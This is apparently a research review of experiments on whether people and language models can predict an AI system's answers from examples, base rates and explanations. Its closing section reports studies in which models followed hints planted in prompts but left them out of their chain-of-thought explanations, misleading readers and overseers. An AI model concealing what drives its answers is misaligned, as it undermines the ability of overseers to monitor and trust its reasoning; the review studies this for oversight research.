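Many of the laboratory studies also trained people by giving them feedback during the task. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies with feedback and found that models beat the judges on 42 of 52 tasks. The gain in correlation averaged 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts, which is too small to rule out no gain. In one study, clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from their responses to inkblots, and the models did clearly worse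 than the judges, by 0.14 to 0.19. The judges were evidently using something that a weighted sum missed. For experts, then, inconsistency explains only a small part of the formula's usual advantage. Poor weights, as in the psychosis data, may often explain more.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that people learned more when researchers told them how the cues were really related to the outcome. Telling people the outcome of each case or showing them their own weights made no detectable difference. This is encouraging for explanations, because an accurate account of which factors an AI system relies on, and how heavily, is the kind of information that helped. However, the benefit appeared in knowledge and consistency taken together, and Karelaia and Hogarth did not report one for achievement itself.

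### Predicting patients and predicting AI systems

Researchers can give an AI system the same input a thousand times, whereas a parole board can release a prisoner only once. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so its answers may vary, and the share of "yes" answers estimates the rate for that exact input to within about three percentage points. Researchers don't have to decide which other cases count as similar. They can also raise the blood pressure in a patient's record, leave everything else unchanged and run the system again to measure the effect of that one cue directly. Allport's objection to judging an individual by the frequencies of a group is much weaker here, because we can often measure the individual system's own frequencies.

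This makes the case for statistical prediction stronger than it was in the clinic, because 15 or 20 examples per cue are easy to collect and fitted weights become practical. But if we can run the system on the exact input that concerns us, we hardly need a forecast. Forecasts matter for inputs nobody has thought of yet and for situations too expensive or dangerous to stage. For those, a formula needs a list of features that connects the new input to the old ones. Burgess could list 21 factors for parole, but there is no such list for everything a user might type. This may be why GPT-4 beat the logistic regression in the comparison by Mills and colleagues, the reverse of the usual clinical result.

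Patient populations usually change gradually, but a developer can replace an AI model overnight, which puts every record of the old version's behavior in doubt, along with any explanation of it. The developer can also replace those records quickly by asking the new version the old questions and comparing the answers, whereas a parole board has to wait years to learn whether its table still works. Even between updates, a rate measured last month can mislead, because the model's users, instructions and tools may change while the model stays the same.

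Sarbin's students also gave accounts of themselves, but researchers can now collect self-explanations from AI models on a much larger scale. A researcher can ask a model to explain thousands of answers in the same format, code the factors it names, and add them to a formula that already uses the record. Sarbin could have run the same test on the interviews. Collecting and coding thousands of accounts from patients would have taken years.

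The predictor may also be a language model, and its forecasts can vary between runs or with small changes in wording. Averaging several runs should help for the same reason that averaging the 29 psychologists did. Goldberg considered that method very inefficient because every psychologist had to judge every case, but a language model can easily be run several times. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between runs. It won't correct a predictor's tendency to forecast the answer it would itself give, because that error recurs in every run, much as most of the psychologists gave too little weight to signs of neurosis.

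## Studies in which people predict what an AI system will do

The parole and college studies compared a count of past outcomes with an expert's fuller knowledge of the person. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) made a similar comparison for an AI system. The system answered questions about photographs, such as "What room is this?", by picking from 1,000 stock answers. It had quirks. For example, when asked for the color of a small object, it could give the main color of the whole scene, even if the object wasn't in the picture.

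Each of 280 crowd workers saw 100 photographs, all paired with the same question. Some had to guess the system's exact answer, and others only whether it would answer correctly. During the first 50 photographs, some workers learned after each guess what the system had done. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which the researchers used for scoring.

Workers who practiced with feedback guessed the system's exact answer 51.11% of the time, compared with 21.27% for workers without feedback. Always guessing the system's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.43%, so the workers with feedback had learned much more than the base rate. At guessing whether the system would be right, workers without feedback scored 62.66%, and those with feedback scored 13.09 points higher. Always guessing "right" would have scored 58.29%.

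The researchers also tried three kinds of explanation. The first was a bar chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The second was a map of the parts of the input that the system weighted most heavily. The third was a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a method that marks the image regions that counted most toward the top answer. None of them made a significant difference. They didn't help workers who had no practice either, which is evidence against the idea that practice had already taught people what the explanations contained.

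Some of the explanations contained little information about when the system would fail. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict failures from the system's top five confidence figures alone, and it was right 61.43% of the time, about three points better than always guessing that the system would be right. The heatmaps were more informative. A network that received the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap reached 73.14%, against 65% for one that received the question and ordinary image features. But the workers had only 50 examples to learn from, while the networks had about 81,000, according to *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier version of the paper. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

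### Five methods for text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network judged whether movie reviews were positive, and another judged from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the students saw four kinds of explanation:

- Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same answer very likely.
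- Prototype shows the most similar case that the model has learned to compare new cases with.
- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the model's answer changes.
- Composite combines all of these.

Before seeing any explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.67% of the model's answers on reviews and 70.74% on income. LIME raised accuracy on income by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 8.83. Prototype raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.53 points, plus or minus 8.55. These were two of 20 comparisons Hase and Bansal made, sorting the same responses once by dataset and once by type of test. The other 18 showed no clear effect. With 20 comparisons, about one should look significant by luck even if no method works. Each combination of method and dataset also had only a handful of students, so the study could easily have missed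 useful effects.

Composite gave students the most information, and they rated it among the best. It improved their accuracy on income by 0.33 points.

An explanation may not apply to the case people are asked to predict. In one example, the model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and Anchor's explanation consisted only of the word "bittersweet". The counterfactual version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, so Anchor's rule about sentences containing "bittersweet" no longer applied. The model judged this version negative, and only seven of the 13 predictions made with explanations were right.

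### Image heatmaps in three tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that Hase and Bansal's students saw the same items twice, first without explanations and then with them, so they may have improved through repetition. Their own experiments had 1,150 crowd workers, each of whom took part in only one condition. Three times, each person studied five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some people also saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. A control group saw maps of what stands out to the eye in each image, which did not depend on the model.

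The table shows accuracy in the third test:

| Task | Images and answers only | With the control map | With heatmaps (range of six methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9–84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5–86.3% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1–62.6% |

The husky model had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, and largely ignored the animal. Heatmaps that repeatedly highlight the snow make this easy to see. People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were about 22 points ahead of those who saw no heatmaps after five images and 21 points ahead after fifteen. On leaves, three methods were significantly better than no heatmap over the three tests, but the people without heatmaps were catching up. Those who saw plain gradient maps led them by 13 points in the first test and by four in the third. For foxes, none of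 the methods helped.

Colin and colleagues checked whether the heatmaps that helped least were also the least faithful, and found no such pattern. They suggest instead that heatmaps show which parts of an image the model relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, a viewer still has to work out whether their shape, size or color affects the answer. The highlighted regions looked more alike between the two fox classes than between the classes in the other tasks, which fits this suggestion, but three tasks are limited evidence.

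### Predicting GPT-4's answers

The systems in the preceding experiments could not explain themselves in words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested explanations that GPT-4 wrote for its own answers, some as a chain of thought and some as a justification afterwards. The 28 volunteers were students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, and most used language models heavily. They saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw the explanation.

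Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Hong and Roth used seven kinds of follow-up question, with 100 predictions for each kind in each phase. Three kinds came from language models that simply received a request for a follow-up. The other four changed the original in a set way:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
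|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| An assumption reversed ("If there were no king of France but a president instead…") | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| A key term replaced ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| A word of degree changed ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% | +2 |

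The overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions in 700. If the two phases were independent, chance would typically shift the overall difference by two or three percentage points, and the difference for a single kind of question by six or seven. Chance variation was probably smaller than that because the same people answered in both phases, but even the six-point gain is weak evidence. The volunteers also had a second chance to think, and no group answered twice without explanations, so the effect of that second chance is unknown.

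When the follow-up question reversed an assumption, people correctly predicted only 36% of GPT-4's answers, while random guessing would have been right half the time. They must have been applying some expectation about GPT-4 that was usually wrong for these questions, and the explanations did very little to correct it.

Participants also wrote down how they reached each prediction, and Hong and Roth describe four patterns in these reasons. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question. One participant read that government programs provide free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and inferred what GPT-4 would say about whether students are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, the follow-up was so close to the original question that people had already predicted the same answer, and the explanation was merely consistent with that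 prediction.

A third group of reasons concerned follow-ups that changed a condition the explanation didn't cover. In one case, GPT-4 had written that something was possible "if all conditions align", and a participant could not tell whether a dealer could still buy a Boeing 737-800 under the new conditions. The missing word "bittersweet" caused much the same difficulty.

In the fourth pattern, some people began with a correct prediction but switched to a wrong one after reading a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and concluded from it that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth don't report how often this happened, so the two-point gain could include many such reversals or only a few.

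Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help people anticipate a model's behavior, though they warn that the sample is too small to measure small effects well. Accuracy rose for five of the seven kinds of question. But the gain was small, and participants had just seen the questions without the explanation, so the results seem to me compatible with no benefit.

### Other studies since 2025

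Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, found a much larger benefit. Their 29 participants watched a simulated rescue agent move around a grid and predicted its next move, first without an explanation and then with one. Participants didn't know whether the agent would clear rubble as soon as it found some or explore every room first. To explain a move, the researchers fitted a decision tree to the agent's recorded behavior, took the branch that applied, and had a language model put it into plain words. With this explanation, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with none, which would raise someone's accuracy from 50% to 80%, for example. Explanations by a human expert did not improve predictions significantly more.

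When participants got the same branch of the tree in stock template sentences, their odds of being right were about one-eighteenth of what they were with the language model's version. Together, the two ratios suggest that people predicted worse with the template than with no explanation.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of partly wrong heatmaps. In the study, 200 people saw jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The heatmap marked that stretch with an overlap of 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people correctly predicted the class of 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the curves respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, and many stayed near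 chance. As with the foxes, people had to work out for themselves what to look for in the marked area.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's chain of thought affected a later one. The researchers took chains of thought for simple math problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Eighty people then tried to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

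In one problem, James runs sprints of 60 meters, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the more obvious choice, the earlier sentence that gives the distance. Presumably the model could still read the distance in the problem, so it lost no information when the researchers deleted that earlier sentence. This task is harder and stranger than predicting a final answer, so the low score doesn't mean that a chain of thought is useless for predicting final answers.

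People also misjudge systems they have set up themselves. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people wrote instructions for a chatbot and estimated its traits, such as empathy or flattery. Their estimates were wrong for 11 of 15 traits when compared with measurements of the model's internal activity. A display of those measurements increased their trust in the chatbot, but that does not show they could predict its behavior better.

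### What people had without the explanation

Five of these studies compared people's predictions with and without an explanation. They differ in how much people knew about the system without it:

| Study | What people had without the explanation | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 50 practice cases with feedback, or no practice | No clear effect either way |
| Hase and Bansal, new cases | 16 examples | −2.6 to +5.7 points, none clear |
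| Hase and Bansal, counterfactuals | The original case and answer | +2.5 to +9.5 points, one clear |
| Colin and colleagues | 5 to 15 examples | Clear gains in two of three tasks |
| Hong and Roth | One question and answer | +2.0 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | One stretch of the agent's movements | About four times the odds, for the best explanation |

Hase and Bansal's two tests give only weak evidence that examples make explanations redundant. Averaged over the five methods, explanations added about six points when students had one related case and almost nothing when they had studied 16 examples. But students in the test with 16 examples also had to remember the explanations, whereas in the other test they could read them next to the question. Colin and colleagues' leaf task gives clearer evidence, because people without heatmaps narrowed the gap as they saw more examples. In the husky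 task, people without heatmaps did not narrow the gap, although the images they studied contained the same snow, so people can evidently study examples for a long time without noticing a pattern in them.

Fewer of these studies gave participants feedback than examples. Baer and colleagues gave everyone feedback, so its effect can't be isolated. Only Chandrasekaran and colleagues varied feedback and explanations independently. Feedback improved accuracy on exact answers by 30 points, while explanations had no detectable effect. Zhang and colleagues found a large gain from explanations but made no such comparison. Their explanation summarized past behavior of the agent that participants had not seen, and a few recorded runs might have shown the agent's strategy just as well.

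The choice of test cases can also make people seem better at predicting a model than they are. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted the output of models that were right on 80% to 90% of the chosen texts, so someone who always gave the true label would have scored at least 80%. Hase and Bansal made sure the model was wrong on half the cases. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird recognition, separately scores whether people name the bird correctly and whether they predict the name the model will give.

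The obvious missing experiment would show people 50 of a language model's past answers, with feedback, before adding the model's self-explanations. It would need many participants, because someone who has learned how a system behaves can't take part in another condition. Human studies are hard to scale, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* gives as the reason researchers have begun to use language models as predictors instead of people.

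## Studies in which a language model does the predicting

A language model can make thousands of predictions in a day and start each one with no memory of the last, so researchers can vary the information it gets much more freely than they can with people. Mills and colleagues used GPT-4 this way in the closest test of whether explanations add anything to base rates and examples. GPT-4 predicted the behavior of two small models from 2023, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl and vicuna-7b-v1.3, which far stronger models have long since replaced.

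Each question came from a template with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank. In one template, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single individual, and the phrases in the blanks specify who the patients are and what would follow from saving them. The researchers kept 15 templates for each of 12 topics. For each template, they recorded the model's answers to 500 questions and held back 50 other questions for testing.

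For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar recorded questions and the probability that the model had given to "yes" on each. In the other conditions it also saw an explanation of each of those ten answers. It never saw an explanation of the answer it had to predict. The researchers tried four kinds of explanation:

- a contrasting case, meaning the most similar recorded question on which the model's "yes" probability differed by more than 20 percentage points
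- a self-explanation
- the 25 words or word fragments with the highest attention scores in the network's last layer
- the 25 with the highest scores from Integrated Gradients, another feature-attribution method

The table shows the average error over the 12 topics, where zero is a perfect forecast:

| What the forecast rests on | flan-alpaca | vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| The model's average answer (base rate) | 0.15 | 0.17 |
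| Its answer to the most similar past question | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A logistic regression fitted to past answers | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 with ten examples | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus contrasting cases | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus self-explanations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus attention scores | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A second measure is the average distance between the forecast and the true probability. Always forecasting the model's average answer was off by 21 percentage points for flan-alpaca and 22 for vicuna. GPT-4 with ten examples was off by 15 points for flan-alpaca and 12 for vicuna. With explanations, it was off by 14 for flan-alpaca and 12 or 13 for vicuna.

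Nearly all of the increase in vicuna's error with self-explanations in the table comes from questions about the model's own abilities and situation, where the error rose from 0.12 to 0.27. The average distance on those questions did not change, and the table's score weights confident misses heavily, so a few such misses probably caused the jump. The clearest improvement was on flattery, where contrasting cases cut the error for flan-alpaca from 0.19 to 0.15. But a contrasting case is itself a recorded question with its answer, so this result supports examples as much as explanations.

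GPT-4 could use good explanations, since it predicted an artificial model much better when given informative ones that the researchers had written by hand. The explanations of the real models probably contained too little information. The attribution methods, for instance, often picked out words such as "would" and "choose" from the closing question rather than details of the scenario.

GPT-4's lead of 0.01 over the logistic regression might disappear on templates chosen some other way, because Mills and colleagues kept the ones on which the regression had done worst. On the other hand, the regression was fitted to all 500 recorded answers per template, while GPT-4 was given only ten. I wouldn't take this as good evidence that either a language model or a fitted formula predicts better.

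The researchers also had ten people make the same kind of forecast for flan-alpaca, on 375 questions from five of the topics, each working for 40 hours. Across all five topics, no kind of explanation made a clear difference to people either. Self-explanations and attributions did help them with hiring decisions, where GPT-4 did equally well without explanations. GPT-4 was more accurate than the people on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues warn that a null result with a strong predictor can therefore hide a benefit to a weaker one.

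### One example and its explanation

Mayne and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using newer models, and many more of them. They tested 18, from Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Of these pairs, 6,000 came from tables of records on subjects such as diabetes, income and bank marketing, and the rest were moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models served as predictors. They always saw the tested model's answer to the first question in a pair, so they had one example of its behavior even without an explanation.

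Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed, ranged from 11% to 37%. Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest NSG and Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small Google model, had the highest. Within the Qwen 3 family, explanations became more useful with each increase in model size, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. Leaving out any one predictor hardly changed the models' ranking.

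So the explanations contain something useful. It is less clear what that is, and whether the predictors could have obtained it more cheaply. The results for the separate predictors help here:

| Predictor | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Share of errors removed | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
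| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The strongest predictor gained 4.8 points and the weakest 11.9. Mayne and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to having less room for improvement, but the share of errors removed also falls, from about a third for the weakest predictor to under a quarter for the strongest. Stronger predictors seem to already have more of the information in the explanations. If that pattern continues, the models available by late 2026 would gain even less.

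A "false change" is a prediction that the system will switch its answer when the answer stays the same. Without explanations, all five predictors often made this mistake. The prompts may have encouraged it, because they presented the system as a doctor or an analyst, and a doctor would plausibly react to higher blood pressure. Explanations roughly halved the rate of false changes for the three weaker predictors and cut it by about a third for the other two.

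This could account for most of the benefit. If a system keeps its answer on two thirds of the pairs, cutting Qwen3-32B's false changes by 18.4 points would raise the predictor's accuracy by about 12 points, which is its entire gain. But an overseer could simply tell the predictor the base rate at which the system keeps its answer. In the same example, always predicting "no change" would be right 67% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen3-32B without explanations. Mayne and colleagues did not compare their predictors with such a rule, so it is unknown how much of the gain the rule would have supplied.

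### Another model's explanation

They tested whether the explanation has to come from the system itself. For each answer, they replaced the system's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The systems' own explanations removed between 30% and 36% of the errors, depending on the family, and the borrowed ones removed between 28% and 33%, or about nine tenths as many.

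The remaining tenth appeared in all five families, even when the borrowed explanation came from a stronger model. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. The saleswoman case, in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave different reasons and later different answers, shows what such knowledge could look like. But the advantage raises accuracy by only about half a point for the Gemma 3 models and just over one point for the GPT-5 models.

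Another model's explanation may work so well because language models learn from similar text and probably weigh cholesterol and blood pressure in similar ways, so one model's reasons are a good guess at another's. Or perhaps any sensible justification keeps the predictor from wrongly expecting the answer to change. Either way, a predictor that is itself a language model might get much of the benefit by writing its own explanation of the first answer before predicting the second. If so, overseers would have little need to ask the system for an explanation. The swap test does not settle this, because the predictors never read explanations they had written themselves.

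### Moral dilemmas and unanimous mistakes

The averages hide large differences between subjects. Explanations removed 42.8% of errors on the diabetes records but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Explanations from the two smallest Qwen 3 models and all the Gemma 3 models made predictions about the dilemmas worse. The worst case Mayne and colleagues report is Gemma 3 12B, whose NSG of −30.4% means predictors made about 30% more errors after reading its explanations.

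In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve, killing four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier, explaining that a car should not actively steer into people. When the women were in the car and the men were crossing, both models chose to swerve, although anyone applying the stated principle would have predicted the barrier again.

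Gains were also small on a set of questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. Explanations removed 9.4% of the errors for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each in the main experiment. A language model wrote the follow-up questions for this set, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the 11% to 37% range should not be applied to ethical or social questions.

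Mayne and colleagues also counted the cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. These made up 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, with the other models they list in between. They call these explanations highly misleading, which is too strong for some of them. The count includes cases that the predictors would have gotten wrong anyway, and cases in which the system answers inconsistently when asked the same question again, which no explanation could have made predictable. But inconsistency is only part of the problem. Someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations.

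Agreement between predictors gives an overseer only weak reassurance. Even for the best model on this measure, five predictors given the explanation were all wrong in about one case in 17.

### Chains of thought, short justifications and quoted sentences

These experiments mostly used one style of explanation. Hong and Roth compared several, using three open models with seven or eight billion parameters that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The follow-up was a different question about the same passage, and GPT-5 mini had to predict the answer, which could be "not answerable". The table shows how many percentage points each format added to the share of answers it predicted exactly, over 1,204 pairs:

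| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The same sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Short justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

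The fluent version started from the same attributions as the quoted sentence but lost most of their value, and one example suggests why. In it, the quoted sentence says that Arthur Woolf found a way in 1804 to lessen heating and cooling in an engine, and that he patented a high-pressure engine in 1805. The rewritten explanation keeps only the patent. That is a sensible summary for someone who just wants to know why the model answered "Arthur Woolf", but the next question may be about the omitted part.

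Such details matter more because the predictor prompts that Hong and Roth print have no slot for the passage. The predictor apparently had to guess answers without the passage, and a quoted sentence supplied part of it. Even a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points for Llama. The influential sentence added much more, so the attribution method contributed something, but part of the gain came from information about the passage rather than about the model.

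The same is true of the chains of thought. A predictor given a chain from one of the other two models kept about 91% of the gain on average, almost the same share as in the swap test by Mayne and colleagues.

Another reason for caution is that the chains of thought in both cases Hong and Roth print deal with the follow-up question, although they were supposed to explain the original answer. In the case about the Office of Eastern Medicine, for instance, the chain discusses the founding date, which is what the follow-up asks about. The original question may have been about the same office, which could explain the overlap. But if the predictor sometimes received a chain written for the follow-up, it was more or less given the answer.

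Hong and Roth also ran a test in which the predictor saw the passage along with each new question. The predictor was a small model they trained to imitate each system, once on the system's answers alone and once on its answers with explanations. Training on quoted sentences now changed accuracy by one point or less, while training on chains of thought still added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. This test is closer to the situation of an overseer who has a record of past answers, and most explanation formats added little to that record. The small model may have learned from the chains of thought to read passages more carefully, which would make it a better imitator even if it learned nothing specific to Llama.

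The success of chains of thought in the passage experiment only appears to contradict Mayne and colleagues, who found that the Qwen 3 models' short explanations helped more than their chains of thought. The two teams used the term for very different texts. The chains in the passage experiment averaged between 31 and 36 words, far fewer than even the Qwen 3 models' short explanations, so a predictor was unlikely to lose track of the reasoning.

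The instructions also differed. The Qwen 3 models had to list the factors that mattered most, which is useful when the next patient differs in one or two of them. The models in the passage experiment had to explain why the answer followed from the text, and often they just repeated it. For example, one justification was, in effect, that Woolf is linked to the patent because the text states that Woolf patented the engine.

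A third result supports neither ranking, because the two formats helped about equally. In their earlier study of yes-or-no questions, the one with 28 volunteers, Hong and Roth also used two language models as predictors. Chains of thought raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by 30.2 points on average, and justifications written after the answer raised it by 31.5. For the stronger predictor, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Together, the three experiments give no reason to prefer one format in general. An explanation in either format helps when it happens to contain information that bears on the next question and that the predictor doesn't already have.

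These gains are also far larger than the volunteers' two-point gain, probably in part because the language models could decline to guess and a refusal presumably counted as a wrong answer. Without explanations, the weaker predictor scored 40.5% on follow-ups with added background facts, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Explanations may have made it more willing to answer without making it much better informed. On the questions that people also judged, the language model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, so a gain measured with a language model is a poor guide to how much a person would gain.

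### Why one study found a benefit and the other did not

Mills and colleagues found that explanations had no benefit on average, while Mayne and colleagues found a benefit for every model. The most important difference is probably that, even without explanations, predictors in the first study had ten similar questions with the system's answers, while those in the second had only one.

A single example gives a predictor little information about which changes in the input would alter the model's answer. If the model's answer is that a patient with normal blood pressure has no heart disease, the predictor can't tell whether blood pressure mattered. An explanation that lists blood pressure among the main factors provides part of that information. The model's answers for ten similar patients provide it more directly, because some of those patients will have high blood pressure. The predictor can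 also see how often the answer stays the same, which is where the predictors in the second study went wrong most often. On this reading, an explanation is partly a substitute for examples, so it helps less when the predictor already has plenty of them.

In the second study, Mayne and colleagues showed that explanations improve on a single example, but they did not test whether explanations improve on several. The only alternative comparison they tried, including in the appendices, gave the predictors no example.

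The studies differ in other ways that could matter. The two models from 2023 were small and probably gave poor explanations. Explanations from Qwen 3 1.7B, which is smaller than either, still added 5.3 points, so size alone does not account for the difference. But Qwen is a later model and may well write better explanations for its size. The questions also differed more from each other in the first study, where test questions contained phrases that appeared nowhere in the record. In the second, most pairs differed in at most two features, and the benefit shrank when pairs could differ in up to five. The scoring is unlikely to be responsible, because the first study scored probabilities and so had the better chance of detecting a modest benefit.

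Nobody has yet varied the number of examples and the presence of explanations in the same experiment. This would be easy to do with the records that Mayne and colleagues used, because for the six tables they kept only records with at least ten near neighbors. Predictors could see the system's answers to one, three or ten of those neighbors, with and without explanations. For now, it is reasonable to expect explanations to improve predictions by four to eleven points for someone who has seen the system handle one similar case, and by less, possibly nothing, for someone with a log of ten.

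## Explanations that leave out what drove the answer

Someone who has already read ten of a system's answers gains from an explanation only if it contains something about the next answer that those ten, and the next question itself, do not reveal. Write x for the new question, y for the system's answer to it, d for the record of past questions and answers, and e for the explanation. The explanation adds information if, at least sometimes:

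P(y | x, d, e) ≠ P(y | x, d)

In words, the probability of an answer changes once we have read the explanation. Information theory measures the average change in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

I(Y; E | X, D) = average of log₂ [ P(y | x, d, e) ÷ P(y | x, d) ]

Suppose a model approves 70% of a certain type of loan application. The reason it gives for an earlier decision is debt 25% of the time and income the other 75%. It then approves 40% of these applications when the reason was debt and 80% when it was income. A reader who predicts rejection in the first case and approval in the second will be right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for always predicting approval. The explanation removes about 0.10 of the original 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If both approval rates were 70%, even a well-written explanation would remove none.

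Now suppose that whoever writes the explanation has only the record d, which the predictor has too. The text can depend on the record, and perhaps on chance, but not on an answer that the system has yet to give. P(e | y, x, d) is then the same for every y and equals P(e | x, d), so the two cancel in Bayes' rule:

P(y | x, d, e) = P(y | x, d) × P(e | y, x, d) ÷ P(e | x, d) = P(y | x, d)

An account written only from the shared record therefore adds nothing for a predictor who can draw every conclusion the record supports. Real predictors can't do that, so such an account can still help them. For example, a decision tree fitted to a thousand recorded moves adds no information to the moves, but a person can read it in a minute. An account can also help when its writer knows things that the predictor doesn't, which may have happened when one model explained another's answers in the swap test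 by Mayne and colleagues.

The argument does not apply to self-explanations. The system that writes the explanation also produced the answer, so the explanation could contain information about that process that is not in the record. Whether it does has to be tested.

### Hints that models follow and do not mention

Researchers can detect an omission by introducing an influence on the answer themselves and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models started to favor the first option, but their explanations generally gave other reasons. A reader of those explanations could not have learned that moving an answer to the top makes the model more likely to pick it.

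Later tests add an explicit hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option C. The researchers run the model with and without the hint, keep the cases in which it switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

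Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, always hinting at a wrong answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on model size but heavily on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a supposedly leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

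The higher figures are not good evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, 39% in the earlier one and 59% in a third, reported in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025). Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment and that the model itself may have changed. The choice of judge alone can change the score a great deal. For Qwen3.5-27B, two methods of judging the same chains gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

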